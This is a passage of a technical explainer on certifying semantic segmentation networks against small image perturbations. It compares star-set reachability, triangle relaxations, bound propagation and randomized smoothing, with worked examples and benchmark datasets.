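# Certifying semantic segmentation networks: reachability verification and randomized smoothing

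## What it means to certify a segmented image

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image. In a photograph taken from a car, the classes might include road, pedestrian and sky, and in a chest X-ray they may be just lung and not lung. Neural networks do this well, and engineers want to use them in driving and medicine, but a change to the image too faint for a person to notice can alter the classes assigned over large areas. A robustness certificate covers one image and a fixed set of altered versions of it, and guarantees that certain pixels keep their class in all of them.

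A segmentation network $f: \mathbb{R}^{h \times w \times c} \to \mathbb{R}^{h \times w \times L}$ takes an image of height $h$ and width $w$ with $c$ colour channels and computes one number, called a logit, for each pixel and each of $L$ classes. Each pixel then gets the class with the largest logit. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, by Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, gives the example of a pixel in a twelve-class scene with logits of 0.6923 for sky, 0.5236 for tree, −1.236 for pedestrian and 0.1236 for building. The network labels it sky, which leads tree by about 0.17. Certification means determining whether any permitted change to the image can close gaps like this one.

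### Attacks and proofs

Attacking a network is a way to look for errors that takes little compute. For each value in the image, the fast gradient sign method finds the direction of change that increases the network's error, then moves the value by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this attack and stronger variants on eight segmentation architectures, with $\epsilon$ from 0.25 to 32 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Even at 0.25, every network made errors. At 32, a visible change, the fast gradient sign method reduced PSPNet's overlap score to 2.5% of its normal value on street scenes and 27.9% on internet photographs.

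One perturbation can do this much damage because modern segmentation networks label each pixel using information from across the image. Each input value therefore influences many output labels, and an attacker can change all the input values slightly at once.

An attack that succeeds proves that a pixel can flip. An attack that fails proves very little, since a better one may exist. *Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023) is a good illustration: its ensemble of new attacks brought pixel accuracy down by over 10% more, on some networks, than earlier attacks had managed. The networks were the same. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, put the relation in one formula. For an image $X$ with correct labels $Y$ and a performance measure $h$, the worst case is

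$$h_\epsilon(X,Y) = \min_{\|\tilde X - X\|_p \le \epsilon} h(f(\tilde X), Y).$$

Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a realistic network, but any attack gives an upper bound on it and any certificate gives a lower bound. When Massena and colleagues plotted both bounds for 500 pet photographs, the gap widened as $\epsilon$ grew. They attribute this to their certificates getting looser at large $\epsilon$ and to the attacks possibly missing the worst perturbations.

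### Which changes count

A certificate must specify its perturbation set, the collection of altered images it covers. Two norms are standard for defining this set. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a change is the largest change to any single value, so an $\ell_\infty$ bound lets every value move a little, independently. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an $\ell_2$ bound limits their combined size, and an attacker can spread the changes across the image or concentrate them in one place.

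$\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ bounds are hard to compare. A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has about 3.1 million values, which we scale to run from 0 to 1. An $\ell_\infty$ bound of 1/255 allows every value to change by one grey level, and the $\ell_2$ length of that change is about 7. Massena and colleagues certify $\ell_2$ radii of 0.1 and 0.17 on images of this size. A radius of 0.17 allows one value to change by 43 grey levels, or all of them by roughly a fortieth of a grey level. A respectable certificate in one norm is therefore very weak in the other. Gaussian noise leads naturally to $\ell_2$ guarantees, while methods that push sets through the network are better suited to sets with flat sides, such as the $\ell_\infty$ box.

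Verification papers also use a much smaller set, the darkening attack. Pal, Lee and Johnson, in *Benchmark*, define it as

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot x^{noise}, \qquad 1 - \Delta_\epsilon \le \epsilon \le 1,$$

where $x^{noise}$ is −1 at pixels brighter than 150 and 0 elsewhere. Bright pixels lose at most one grey level, dark pixels stay as they are, and $\Delta_\epsilon$ sets how much the dimming can vary. In their experiments they darken between one and five pixels. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, use the same name for something harsher. They pick bright pixels at random and let each colour channel of each chosen pixel vary separately, with full black as the far end of the range. Two results "under darkening" may therefore be about very different amounts of darkness. What the versions share is a small number of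 free coefficients, one per chosen pixel or channel at most, where a full $\ell_\infty$ box has one for every value in the image. Set-based methods are far more comfortable with the former.

### Robust, non-robust and unknown pixels

A verifier is *sound* if everything it proves is true. It is *complete* if it also finds either a proof or a counterexample for every statement. Completeness takes a lot of computation, so most work on segmentation gives it up. The verifier instead computes a set somewhat larger than the true set of outputs, so its proofs are valid but it fails to prove some true statements. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, also relaxes soundness, since its guarantee holds only with a high probability that the user chooses.

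A set of possible outputs gives an interval of possible logits for each pixel and class, and Hashemi and colleagues use these intervals to label each pixel robust, unknown or non-robust. Suppose the sky logit in the example above stays between 0.60 and 0.75 over the whole perturbation set and no other logit exceeds 0.58. The pixel is then robust, because sky always has the highest logit. If the tree logit can reach 0.62, the intervals overlap and the pixel is unknown. If another class's lowest possible logit is above the highest possible logit of every other class, including sky, the label has certainly changed and the pixel is non-robust.

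An overlap between the logit intervals does not show that the label can change. The two logits might rise and fall together and never swap order, or the intervals might be wide only because the verifier's set is too large. The papers are not consistent about what an unknown pixel is. Hashemi and colleagues define it as one whose label changes under some perturbations but not others, which would be a real failure of robustness. Pal and colleagues define it as one about which the verifier can guarantee nothing either way, which is all that an overlap shows.

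A pixel is "non-robust" if its label changes under *every* perturbation in the set. An $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ ball contains the original image, on which the label is by definition unchanged, so no sound verifier can find a non-robust pixel there. A count of zero non-robust pixels for an $\ell_\infty$ ball is therefore not evidence of a good network. Pixels can be non-robust only when the set excludes the original image, as the darkening set does when it requires some minimum dimming.

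### Two million statements at once

Certifying an image classifier requires one verdict per image, while certifying a segmentation network requires one per pixel. A street scene of 1024 by 2048 pixels therefore needs 2,097,152 verdicts, all for the same perturbation set, and with 19 classes they depend on nearly 40 million logits. The tutorial *Semantic Segmentation*, in the documentation of the verification tool NNV, counts 180,224 outputs for a 128 by 128 image with 11 classes and describes full analysis even at that size as extremely demanding.

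The obvious certificate would cover the entire map, with every label fixed. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, explain why this fails. One can treat the whole map as a single giant class, but then a flip in one pixel changes the class. One can certify the pixels separately and report the smallest radius, but then a single unstable pixel drags the radius to nothing. Large images nearly always contain such pixels, typically along the borders where two classes meet. Even if every pixel were stable with probability 99.9999%, and independently of the others, all 2.1 million would hold together only about 12% of the time. (Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so this only gives a feel for the scale.)

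Statistical methods also have some chance of error on each pixel they certify. If that chance is 0.1%, one street scene of about 2.1 million pixels could contain some 2,100 false certificates.

The solution is to certify pixels individually, leave out those that cannot be certified, and report how many remain. This makes the problem manageable, but counting all the uncertified pixels can overstate the harm one perturbation can do, because two pixels may be vulnerable to opposite changes of the image, so that no single perturbation flips both. Massena and colleagues reduce this overstatement for networks built so that their output can change only at a limited rate. They compute for each pixel the perturbation size $R$ below which it cannot flip, sort the pixels from most to least fragile, and add up $R^2$ until the sum exceeds $\epsilon^2$. One $\ell_2$ perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can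 flip at most as many pixels as were added before the sum exceeded $\epsilon^2$.

### Scores

Two scores measure ordinary segmentation quality. *Pixel accuracy* is the share of pixels whose label matches the human annotation. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is computed for each class as the number of pixels that both the prediction and the annotation assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mean over classes is the mIoU. Pixel accuracy can be much higher than mIoU because it depends mostly on the large regions. For example, one of the digit-segmentation networks of Pal and colleagues has a pixel accuracy of 96.6% and an mIoU of 0.62. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* shows that even mIoU can hide the loss of small objects when pixel counts are summed over a whole test set, and proposes computing mIoU for each image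 and then averaging.

Verifiers have scores of their own. *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*, the paper that brought verification to these networks, counted the percentage of pixels proved robust and introduced a robust form of IoU. In the notation of Pal and colleagues:

- The robustness value is $RV = 100 \times N_{robust} / N_{pixels}$.
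- The robustness sensitivity is $RS = (N_{nonrobust} + N_{unknown}) / N_{attacked}$, the number of output pixels lost per input pixel attacked. It has no upper limit of 1.
- The robust IoU is the mean, over labels, of the IoU between the reference map and the map the verifier obtains under attack.

Their worked example is a 4 by 4 image with the digit 1 in three pixels and background in the other thirteen. The attack darkens two pixels by one grey level, and the network then labels two background pixels as 7. Fourteen of the sixteen pixels keep their correct labels, so RV is 87.5%. Two attacked pixels change two output labels, so RS is 1. The IoU is 3/3 for the digit 1, 11/13 for the background and 0 for the 7, which is not in the image, so the mean is 0.6154. Most of the drop comes from including the 7; over the two real classes alone the mean would be 0.92.

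The robustness value needs no annotation if "robust" means that the label stays what the network first predicted, which is how Hashemi and colleagues define it. That makes it usable on new images. It also means that a network which labels everything as background scores a perfect 100%, so the number is worth little without an accuracy beside it. (Pal and colleagues add in a footnote that a robust pixel keeps its *correct* classification, which is a stricter requirement.)

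*Certified accuracy* is the share of pixels that are both correct and certified. A smoothed network may abstain from labeling a pixel whose votes are too divided, and the *abstention rate* is the share of pixels it leaves unlabeled. Fischer and colleagues list this rate in its own column next to accuracy and mIoU. Massena and colleagues count every abstention as an error because it leaves a downstream system without a label it needs.

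Some uses call for a measure other than the average over all pixels. In colon images, what matters is how much of a polyp the network misses, and Massena and colleagues certify a bound on this. For an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, they guarantee that the network misses at most 61% of the polyp pixels. The guarantee is sound but still too loose to reassure a surgeon much.

### The benchmark images

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Pixels | Classes |
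| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | one handwritten digit | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 digits and background |
| M2NIST | up to three digits, not overlapping | 64 × 84 | 5,376 | 10 digits and background |
| OCTA-500 | scans of the retina | 304 × 304 | 92,416 | 2 |
| Pascal Context | varied photographs | resized to 480 × 480 | 230,400 | 59 and background |
| Lung X-rays | chest radiographs | 512 × 512 | 262,144 | 2 |
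| CamVid | urban driving | 720 × 960 | 691,200 | 11 or 12 |
| Cityscapes | street scenes from a car | 1024 × 2048 | 2,097,152 | 30, of which 19 count |

The digit sets are easy by design, with clean shapes on an empty background, and a Cityscapes image has about 2,700 times as many pixels as an MNIST one. CamVid has 11 classes in NNV's description, but the network that Hashemi and colleagues verify has 12 outputs per pixel. The X-rays and retinal scans have only two classes, so the network needs just one score per pixel and a cut-off.

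Cityscapes results need the most care because papers use the dataset at different resolutions. Fischer and colleagues certify the full 1024 by 2048 map. Massena and colleagues work on 1024 by 1024 images, and Arnab and colleagues shrank the images to 512 by 1024 before attacking them. Hashemi and colleagues feed in the full image but analyse the network's logits at 256 by 512, a sixteenth as many pixels.

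## How a reachable set is computed through a segmentation network

A reachability verifier passes the perturbation set through the network one layer at a time and determines the pixel labels from the output set. This requires a finite representation of infinitely many images. The first verifier for segmentation networks used star sets.

### Star sets and ImageStars

A star set is a centre plus weighted basis vectors, with linear constraints on the weights. VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, a documentation page from the group that develops the tool NNV, gives a definition that amounts to

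$$S = \{\, v_0 + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; C\alpha \le d \,\}.$$

Here $v_0$ is the centre, $v_1, \dots, v_m$ are the basis vectors (also called generators), and the matrix $C$ and vector $d$ define the constraints on the weights $\alpha$. Star sets can represent any bounded convex shape with flat sides, but not an exact $\ell_2$ ball, because its surface is curved.

Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, replaced the vectors with images. In an ImageStar, the centre is an image and each generator is an array of the same height, width and number of channels. Their running example is a 4 by 4 grey image in which one pixel's value may change by up to 2 in either direction. The centre is the original image, the single generator has a 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else, and the constraint on its coefficient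 is $-2 \le \alpha \le 2$.

An $\ell_\infty$ ball needs one generator for every value in the image, with each weight ranging from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. An M2NIST image needs 5,376 generators of 5,376 values each, about 29 million numbers, which is manageable. A full Cityscapes image needs 6.3 million generators of 6.3 million values each, which would take about 158 terabytes in single precision if stored in full. By contrast, a perturbation that only darkens five grey pixels needs five generators, whatever the size of the image.

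### Layers that map a star exactly

Convolution computes each output value as a weighted sum of nearby input values plus a constant, the bias. Since the sum is linear, one can apply it to the centre and the generators separately:

$$\mathrm{Conv}\Big(v_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j v_j\Big) = \mathrm{Conv}(v_0) + \sum_j \alpha_j\, \mathrm{Conv}_0(v_j),$$

where $\mathrm{Conv}_0$ is the same convolution without the bias. The right-hand side is again an ImageStar, with a new centre, new generators and the old constraints. It contains exactly the images that the layer can produce, so the step loses nothing, and it costs $m+1$ ordinary convolutions.

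Tran and colleagues apply this to their 4 by 4 image with a 2 by 2 filter that moves two pixels at a time. The filter has weights 1 and 1 in its top row, −1 and 0 in its bottom row, and a bias of −1. The varying pixel falls under a weight of 1, so one value in the 2 by 2 output changes by the same amount as $\alpha$ and the other three stay fixed.

Segmentation networks also use two kinds of convolution that are rare in image classifiers. Dilated convolution spaces the filter's weights apart so that each output depends on a wider area. For example, a 3 by 3 filter with a dilation factor of 4 spans 9 by 9 pixels but still has nine weights. Transposed convolution enlarges the image, which the second half of the network must do to return to full resolution. It multiplies the whole filter by each input value, places the copies at intervals in a larger output, and adds them where they overlap.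 In one dimension, with filter (1, 2, 1) and copies two places apart, the input $(a, b)$ becomes $(a,\ 2a,\ a+b,\ 2b,\ b)$. Every output is still a weighted sum of the inputs, so if $a = 3 + \alpha$, the generator of the output is (1, 2, 1, 0, 0).

Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights. After training, batch normalisation uses a stored mean and variance, so it only shifts and rescales each channel. Skip connections, which add an early layer's output to a later layer's, can also be handled exactly. Both branches share the same weights on their generators, so the verifier can add their centres and generators.

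If a network had only layers like these, the whole of it would reduce to one linear map, and certifying it would be easy.

### What ReLU does to a star

A ReLU replaces negative values with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Most segmentation networks apply it to every value after most convolutions. Inside a star, the input $z$ of a neuron is a linear function of the weights, $z = v_0^{(i)} + \sum_j \alpha_j v_j^{(i)}$, where $(i)$ picks out the neuron's entry in each array. What happens next depends on the lowest value $l$ and the highest value $u$ that $z$ can take. Finding them exactly takes two linear programs, which are optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints:

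$$l = \min_{C\alpha \le d}\ v_0^{(i)} + \sum_j \alpha_j v_j^{(i)}, \qquad u = \max_{C\alpha \le d}\ v_0^{(i)} + \sum_j \alpha_j v_j^{(i)}.$$

If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU leaves the value unchanged. If $u \le 0$, the output is always zero, and the verifier sets the neuron's entry to zero in the centre and in every generator. Both cases are exact. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron's input range crosses zero, so the output is no longer a linear function of the weights and a single star cannot represent it exactly.

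#### Splitting

One way to handle a ReLU is to split the star in two. In an example from Tran and colleagues, a pixel has value $-1 + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ runs from −2 to 2. In the part with $\alpha \ge 1$ the pixel keeps its value, and in the part with $\alpha \le 1$ it becomes zero. Each part is a star with one more constraint, and together they contain exactly the possible outputs. The verifier then passes both through the rest of the network, splitting again wherever a neuron's input can be either positive or negative.

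A layer with $N$ crossing neurons can produce up to $2^N$ stars. VeriVITAL lists three ways to keep the number down: dropping branches whose constraints contradict each other, processing branches in parallel, and starting from smaller input sets.

The worst case occurs only when the input set has many free weights. A star with one weight is a line segment, and $N$ crossing neurons in a layer can cut a segment into at most $N+1$ pieces. With two weights and 100 crossing neurons, the limit is 5,051 pieces, compared with a worst case of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. This helps explain how Tran and colleagues could run exact analysis on VGG16 and VGG19, two large image classifiers. Their input sets were short line segments between a photograph of a bell pepper and an attacked copy of it. Each analysis took about 64 seconds on VGG16 and between 67 and 1,770 seconds on VGG19. An $\ell_\infty$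 ball has many free weights, so it doesn't benefit from these low limits.

#### The triangle relaxation

The alternative is to keep one star and let it grow. For each crossing neuron the verifier adds a new weight $y$ that stands for the output, and three constraints:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l).$$

In a plot of $y$ against $z$, these inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. The ReLU runs along its two lower sides. The star now contains every output the network can produce, along with combinations of values it cannot.

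In the example with $z = -1+\alpha$, the range is $[-3, 1]$, so the upper constraint is $y \le 0.5 + 0.25\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the true output is 0, but the triangle includes values up to 0.75. This is the largest error for that neuron. In general, the largest error is $-lu/(u-l)$ and occurs at $z = 0$.

To build the new star, the verifier zeroes the neuron's entry in the centre and in the old generators, then adds one generator with a 1 in that position. Each generator is as large as the layer, and layers in segmentation networks stay large all the way to the output. A layer with 64 channels at M2NIST's resolution has 344,064 values. If a tenth of them cross zero, the verifier adds some 34,000 generators of that size, which take up about 47 gigabytes in single precision unless it avoids storing the zeros.

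#### Max-pooling

Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small block of pixels, and which pixel holds it can depend on the weights. In the 4 by 4 example, one block contains $4 + \alpha$, 3, 2 and 0. The maximum is $4 + \alpha$ when $\alpha \ge -1$ and 3 when $\alpha \le -1$, so exact analysis splits the star at $\alpha = -1$. With blocks of $p_1 \times p_2$ pixels, the worst-case number of stars is $p_1 p_2$ raised to the number of output values.

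To avoid the split, Tran and colleagues add one new weight $y$ with $y \ge 4 + \alpha$, $y \ge 3$ and $y \le 6$, where 6 is the highest value anything in the block can reach. The flat upper limit makes this looser than necessary. At $\alpha = -2$ the true maximum is 3, but the constraints allow values up to 6. Writing the maximum as $3 + \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + \alpha)$ and using the triangle would give an upper limit of $4.5 + 0.75\alpha$, which is exactly 3 at $\alpha = -2$. However, the flat limit needs only one inequality for any number of candidates.

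*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* recommends designing the network around these facts. In its experiments, networks with average pooling, transposed convolution and as few ReLU layers as possible were accurate, more robust and easier to verify. This is expected from the layer rules, since average pooling and transposed convolution add no constraints or approximation error to a star.

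### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, 0.6 and 0.4, and let each move by up to 0.1. As a star, the inputs are $x_1 = 0.6 + \alpha_1$ and $x_2 = 0.4 + \alpha_2$, with both weights between −0.1 and 0.1. Two neurons compute

$$h_1 = x_1 - x_2 = 0.2 + \alpha_1 - \alpha_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1 = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2.$$

Suppose the network labels a pixel "road" if the margin $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2) + c$ is positive, for some constant $c$. On the original image the margin is $0.2 + c$. Certifying this label requires finding the lowest margin over all permitted inputs.

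The simplest method tracks a separate interval for each neuron. $h_1$ lies in $[0, 0.4]$ and $h_2$ in $[-0.2, 0.2]$, so after the ReLUs the intervals are $[0, 0.4]$ and $[0, 0.2]$. The lower bound on the margin is $0 - 0.2 + c = c - 0.2$. This bound pairs the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, but no input produces both, because the lowest $h_1$ needs $x_1 = 0.5$ and the highest $h_2$ needs $x_1 = 0.7$.

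*Star with the triangle.* $h_1$ is never negative, so its ReLU does nothing. $h_2$ crosses zero, and its output $y$ must satisfy $y \ge 0$, $y \ge h_2$ and $y \le 0.5(h_2 + 0.2)$. The margin is lowest when $y$ is as large as possible, which gives

$$0.2 + \alpha_1 - \alpha_2 - \big(0.1 + 0.5(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\big) + c = 0.1 + 0.5\alpha_1 - 1.5\alpha_2 + c.$$

The margin has its minimum, $c - 0.1$, at $\alpha_1 = -0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.1$. Both inputs are 0.5 there and $h_2$ is 0, so the true ReLU output is also 0. The triangle allows an output of 0.1, and this difference accounts for the whole error.

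*Exact splitting.* The margin is $0.2 - 2\alpha_2 + c$ where $h_2 \ge 0$ and $0.2 + \alpha_1 - \alpha_2 + c$ where $h_2 \le 0$. Both expressions are at least $c$, and the margin equals $c$ when both inputs are 0.5, so $c$ is the true minimum.

| Method | Lowest margin | With $c = 0.15$ | With $c = 0.05$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | $c - 0.2$ | −0.05, unknown | −0.15, unknown |
| Star with the triangle | $c - 0.1$ | 0.05, robust | −0.05, unknown |
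| Exact splitting | $c$ | 0.15, robust | 0.05, robust |

The pixel is robust for both values of $c$. With $c = 0.05$, only the exact method proves it.

A tighter relaxation can also close the last gap, without splitting. The triangle uses only the overall range of $h_2$, although $h_2$ is a sum of two inputs that each have their own range. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) derives a tighter relaxation that uses all the inputs of the neuron. Here it adds the inequalities $y \le \alpha_1 + 0.1$ and $y \le \alpha_2 + 0.1$. The triangle's upper limit is the average of these two limits, so it is weaker. With the new inequalities, the lowest margin is $c$. The complete description can need exponentially many inequalities, but the algorithm finds a violated one in linear time and adds inequalities only as needed.

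*SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports that even a verifier that solves the full linear program with a triangle at every crossing neuron usually certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than an exact verifier does. This comparison is possible only on networks small enough for the exact verifier to finish, so the result may not hold for segmentation networks.

### Relaxed reachability

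The triangle method avoids exponentially many stars but requires solving many linear programs. Tran and colleagues estimate the time for a layer of 224 by 224 by 32 values. At 0.01 seconds per program and two programs per value, finding every range takes about nine hours, which they round to ten. The programs take longer to solve in later layers, because every triangle adds a variable and three constraints to all the programs that follow. When they timed the computation on VGG19, the ReLU and max-pooling layers took most of the time because of the linear programs.

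Most of these programs are unnecessary, because a cheap estimate can often show that a neuron does not cross zero. If each weight $\alpha_j$ lies between $a_j$ and $b_j$, then

$$\hat l = v_0^{(i)} + \sum_j \min\big(v_j^{(i)} a_j,\ v_j^{(i)} b_j\big)$$

is a valid lower bound on the neuron's input, and replacing min with max gives an upper bound. Computing these takes only multiplication and addition. Tran and colleagues use the estimate to set aside the neurons that clearly stay on one side of zero, then solve the exact programs for the rest.

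The relaxed method of 2021 also skips some of the exact programs for the remaining neurons, those that may cross zero. The user sets a relaxation factor between 0 and 1, which is the share of these neurons that get only estimated bounds. At 0, the verifier solves the programs for all of them, and at 1 it solves none and builds every triangle from the estimates. NNV's segmentation tutorial uses a factor of 0.5 for an M2NIST image with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.005, a little over one grey level. The results remain sound at any setting, because a triangle built from wider bounds contains the one built from exact bounds.

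The estimate ignores the constraints that tie the weights together. The first ReLU layer under an $\ell_\infty$ ball has no such constraints, so the estimate is exact there, but it is loose deeper in the network. Suppose the margin from the worked example, with $c = 0.15$, feeds into another ReLU. The weights are now $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $y$, with $y$ between 0 and 0.2. The estimate gives a range of $[-0.05, 0.55]$, so the neuron seems to cross zero and gets a triangle. The two linear programs give $[0.05, 0.55]$, so the neuron is always positive and needs no triangle. Skipping the programs adds error that widens the ranges of every neuron that depends on this one.

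The relaxed method offers four rules for choosing which programs to solve: pick neurons at random, or rank them by the area of the estimated triangle, the width of the range $u - l$, or the size of the estimated bounds. A neuron with estimated range $[-0.1, 3]$ has a width of 3.1 and a triangle area ($-lu/2$) of 0.15, while one with range $[-1, 1]$ has a width of 2 and an area of 0.5, so width favors the first neuron and area the second. The largest possible error is about 0.10 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so area seems the more sensible guide. However, a small improvement in the first neuron's lower bound would lift it above zero and remove the error completely, and none of the four rules takes this into account.

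How much precision is lost depends on the network. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) tested this tradeoff on networks that classify graphs. On ENZYMES, a set of protein graphs, the full method verified 45 graphs at about 8 seconds each. With a factor of 0.9, the verifier proved 44 of them robust at about 1 second each. This result may not carry over to segmentation networks, particularly deep ones, where loose bounds compound over more layers.

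A verifier can also combine the settings. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the entry built on star sets first looks for a counterexample and, if it finds none, tries to prove the property by reachability with iterative refinement. It chooses the initial reachability method according to the size of the network and its input. For larger problems, it also has a method based on conformal prediction, whose guarantees are only probabilistic.

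### From logits to pixel labels

At the end of the network, the verifier has a star whose entries are logits. It can ignore any softmax layer that follows, since softmax does not change which logit is largest. To label a pixel that the network classifies as road, the verifier has to determine whether any of that pixel's other logits can exceed its road logit.

The simplest test is to compare logit intervals, as in the earlier example of sky and tree. Direct comparison works on the difference instead. If $y_k$ is the road logit and $y_j$ a rival, then $y_k - y_j$ is also a linear function of the weights, and one linear program finds its minimum:

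$$\min_{C\alpha \le d}\ (y_k - y_j).$$

The pixel is robust if this minimum is positive for every rival class. VeriVITAL describes the same test geometrically, as checking whether the star intersects the half-space in which the rival class has the higher score.

Comparing intervals and comparing logits directly can give different results even when the reachable set is exact. In the worked example, let the road logit be $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) + c$ and the rival logit be $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$. Their true ranges are $[c,\ c + 0.4]$ and $[0,\ 0.2]$. With $c = 0.15$ the ranges overlap, so comparing intervals leaves the pixel unknown. A tighter verifier would not help, because these ranges are already exact. Direct comparison certifies the pixel for $c = 0.15$ with the triangle relaxation, and for $c = 0.05$ as well with exact splitting.

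Direct comparison also requires fewer programs. With $L$ classes, it needs $L - 1$ per pixel, while finding the full range of every logit needs $2L$. An M2NIST image with 11 classes takes 53,760 programs instead of 118,272, and a full Cityscapes image with 19 classes takes about 38 million instead of 80 million. At Tran and colleagues' 0.01 seconds per program, 38 million would take more than four days, and in practice a program over a large star takes longer. Fast estimates of the difference can decide many pixels first, leaving the programs for the rest.

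If the test fails on an over-approximation, the pixel is unknown, but if it fails on an exact reachable set, some permitted image changes the label, and the verifier can recover that image from the weights. Tran and colleagues saw this difference on VGG19 with an input set 98% of the way to the attacked image. The exact analysis found an image that the network classified as a strawberry, while the over-approximate analysis returned "unknown".

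One such image is not enough to call the pixel non-robust. The verifier can prove this by finding a rival class that scores higher than the original class everywhere in the reachable set, meaning that the *maximum* of $y_k - y_j$ is negative. An over-approximation of the reachable set is enough, since a rival that scores higher throughout the larger set also does so throughout the true one.

### Bound propagation

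The main alternative to star sets is bound propagation, whose best-known implementation is α,β-CROWN. Star-set methods work forward through the network and describe all the outputs together. Bound propagation starts from one output quantity, such as the margin between two logits, and works backwards to find a linear function of the input that never exceeds that quantity.

At each crossing neuron, bound propagation replaces the ReLU with two straight lines. The upper line is the same as the triangle's. The lower line gives $y \ge s z$, where the slope $s$ can be anything from 0 to 1. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes this slope, which is the α in the tool's name, as a parameter that the verifier can optimise. The triangle has both $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge z$ as lower limits, while bound propagation can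 use only one lower line each time it computes a bound.

This loses nothing in the worked example. The margin contains $-\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$, so a lower bound needs only the upper line, and the result is the same function as before, $0.1 + 0.5\alpha_1 - 1.5\alpha_2 + c$. The signs of a linear function's coefficients determine where it reaches its minimum over a box, so the minimum here is $0.1 - 0.05 - 0.15 + c = c - 0.1$. This calculation requires no linear program, and the arithmetic runs well on graphics processors.

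When the bound is too weak, α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound. It picks one crossing neuron and computes a new bound for each of the cases $z \ge 0$ and $z \le 0$. The neuron is linear in each case, so its error disappears. If a case still has a negative bound, α,β-CROWN splits that case on another neuron. In the example, one split on $h_2$ gives a bound of $c$ in both cases, which certifies the pixel even for $c = 0.05$. Branch and bound stops splitting once the bounds are good enough, unlike exact star analysis, which splits at every crossing neuron it meets. It can still need a huge number of splits if the neurons are chosen poorly, so much of the research concerns how to choose them.

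Tran and colleagues compared their star method with DeepPoly, an earlier bound-propagation method that sets its lower line by a fixed rule. On a medium-sized digit classifier under their largest perturbation, the star method proved 88 of 100 images robust, compared with 38 for DeepPoly. It was also faster in this test, taking 2,462 seconds against 3,148. The tightness result is credible because the triangle is a strictly tighter relaxation than any pair of lines. The timing is much less informative because they ran their own version of DeepPoly inside NNV on an ordinary processor. The comparison also predates tools that optimise the slope of the lower line.

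The direction of propagation also affects how much computation segmentation needs. One forward pass of a star covers every pixel, but each margin then needs its own linear program. Backward bound propagation needs a separate pass for each margin, about 38 million for a full Cityscapes image before any branching. Graphics processors can run many of these passes together, but each batch takes memory, and branch and bound then multiplies the work for every pixel that the first bound leaves undecided.

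## How large a segmentation network can be verified without sampling

Deterministic verifiers have certified labels in digit images of 784 pixels and, after hours or days of computing, in medical scans of about 33,000 voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels). On images of 92,000 pixels, both tools that researchers tried ran out of memory. For a network designed to be certifiable, computing a certificate on an image of a million pixels takes a tenth of a second, but the certificate covers only very small perturbations.

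### Handwritten digits

*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (2021) introduced the first method and the first test networks. Pal and colleagues later took five of those networks, trained three more, and published all eight as a benchmark for other tools. Three label MNIST digits and five label M2NIST images. Their pixel accuracy is between 96.6% and 98.0%, and their mIoU is between 0.62 and 0.87.

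The 2021 experiments favoured average pooling, transposed convolution and few ReLU layers. This is probably partly because pooling that halves the height and width leaves the next layers with a quarter as many values per channel, so fewer ReLU inputs can cross zero. Dilated convolution keeps every layer at full size. Relaxation, which skips a chosen share of the linear programs, cut verification time significantly for networks whose ReLU layers take up most of the analysis time.

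Average pooling seems to do little harm to accuracy, based on the figures from Pal and colleagues. Of the two 21-layer MNIST networks, the one with average pooling has an mIoU of 0.87 and the other 0.83. Of the five M2NIST networks, both the best (0.83) and the worst (0.62) use average pooling, so other design choices matter at least as much.

Their verification experiment covers only the three MNIST networks, and they give no run times. They used the triangle relaxation in NNV on 100 images, with one to five bright pixels darkened by up to one grey level. The average robustness value stayed above about 99.985%, which is at most one uncertified pixel for every eight images. The robust IoU fell further, though it stayed above about 0.97, because one extra label lowers the mean, as in the 4 by 4 example. Fewer than one such image in ten would explain the drop.

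These results are nearly perfect because the perturbations are tiny. An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so if five pixels may each lose one level, there are only $2^5 = 32$ possible images, and running the network 32 times would check them all. The verifier also covers the fractional values in between, which can arise only if the image is rescaled before it reaches the network.

### A U-Net in the verification competition

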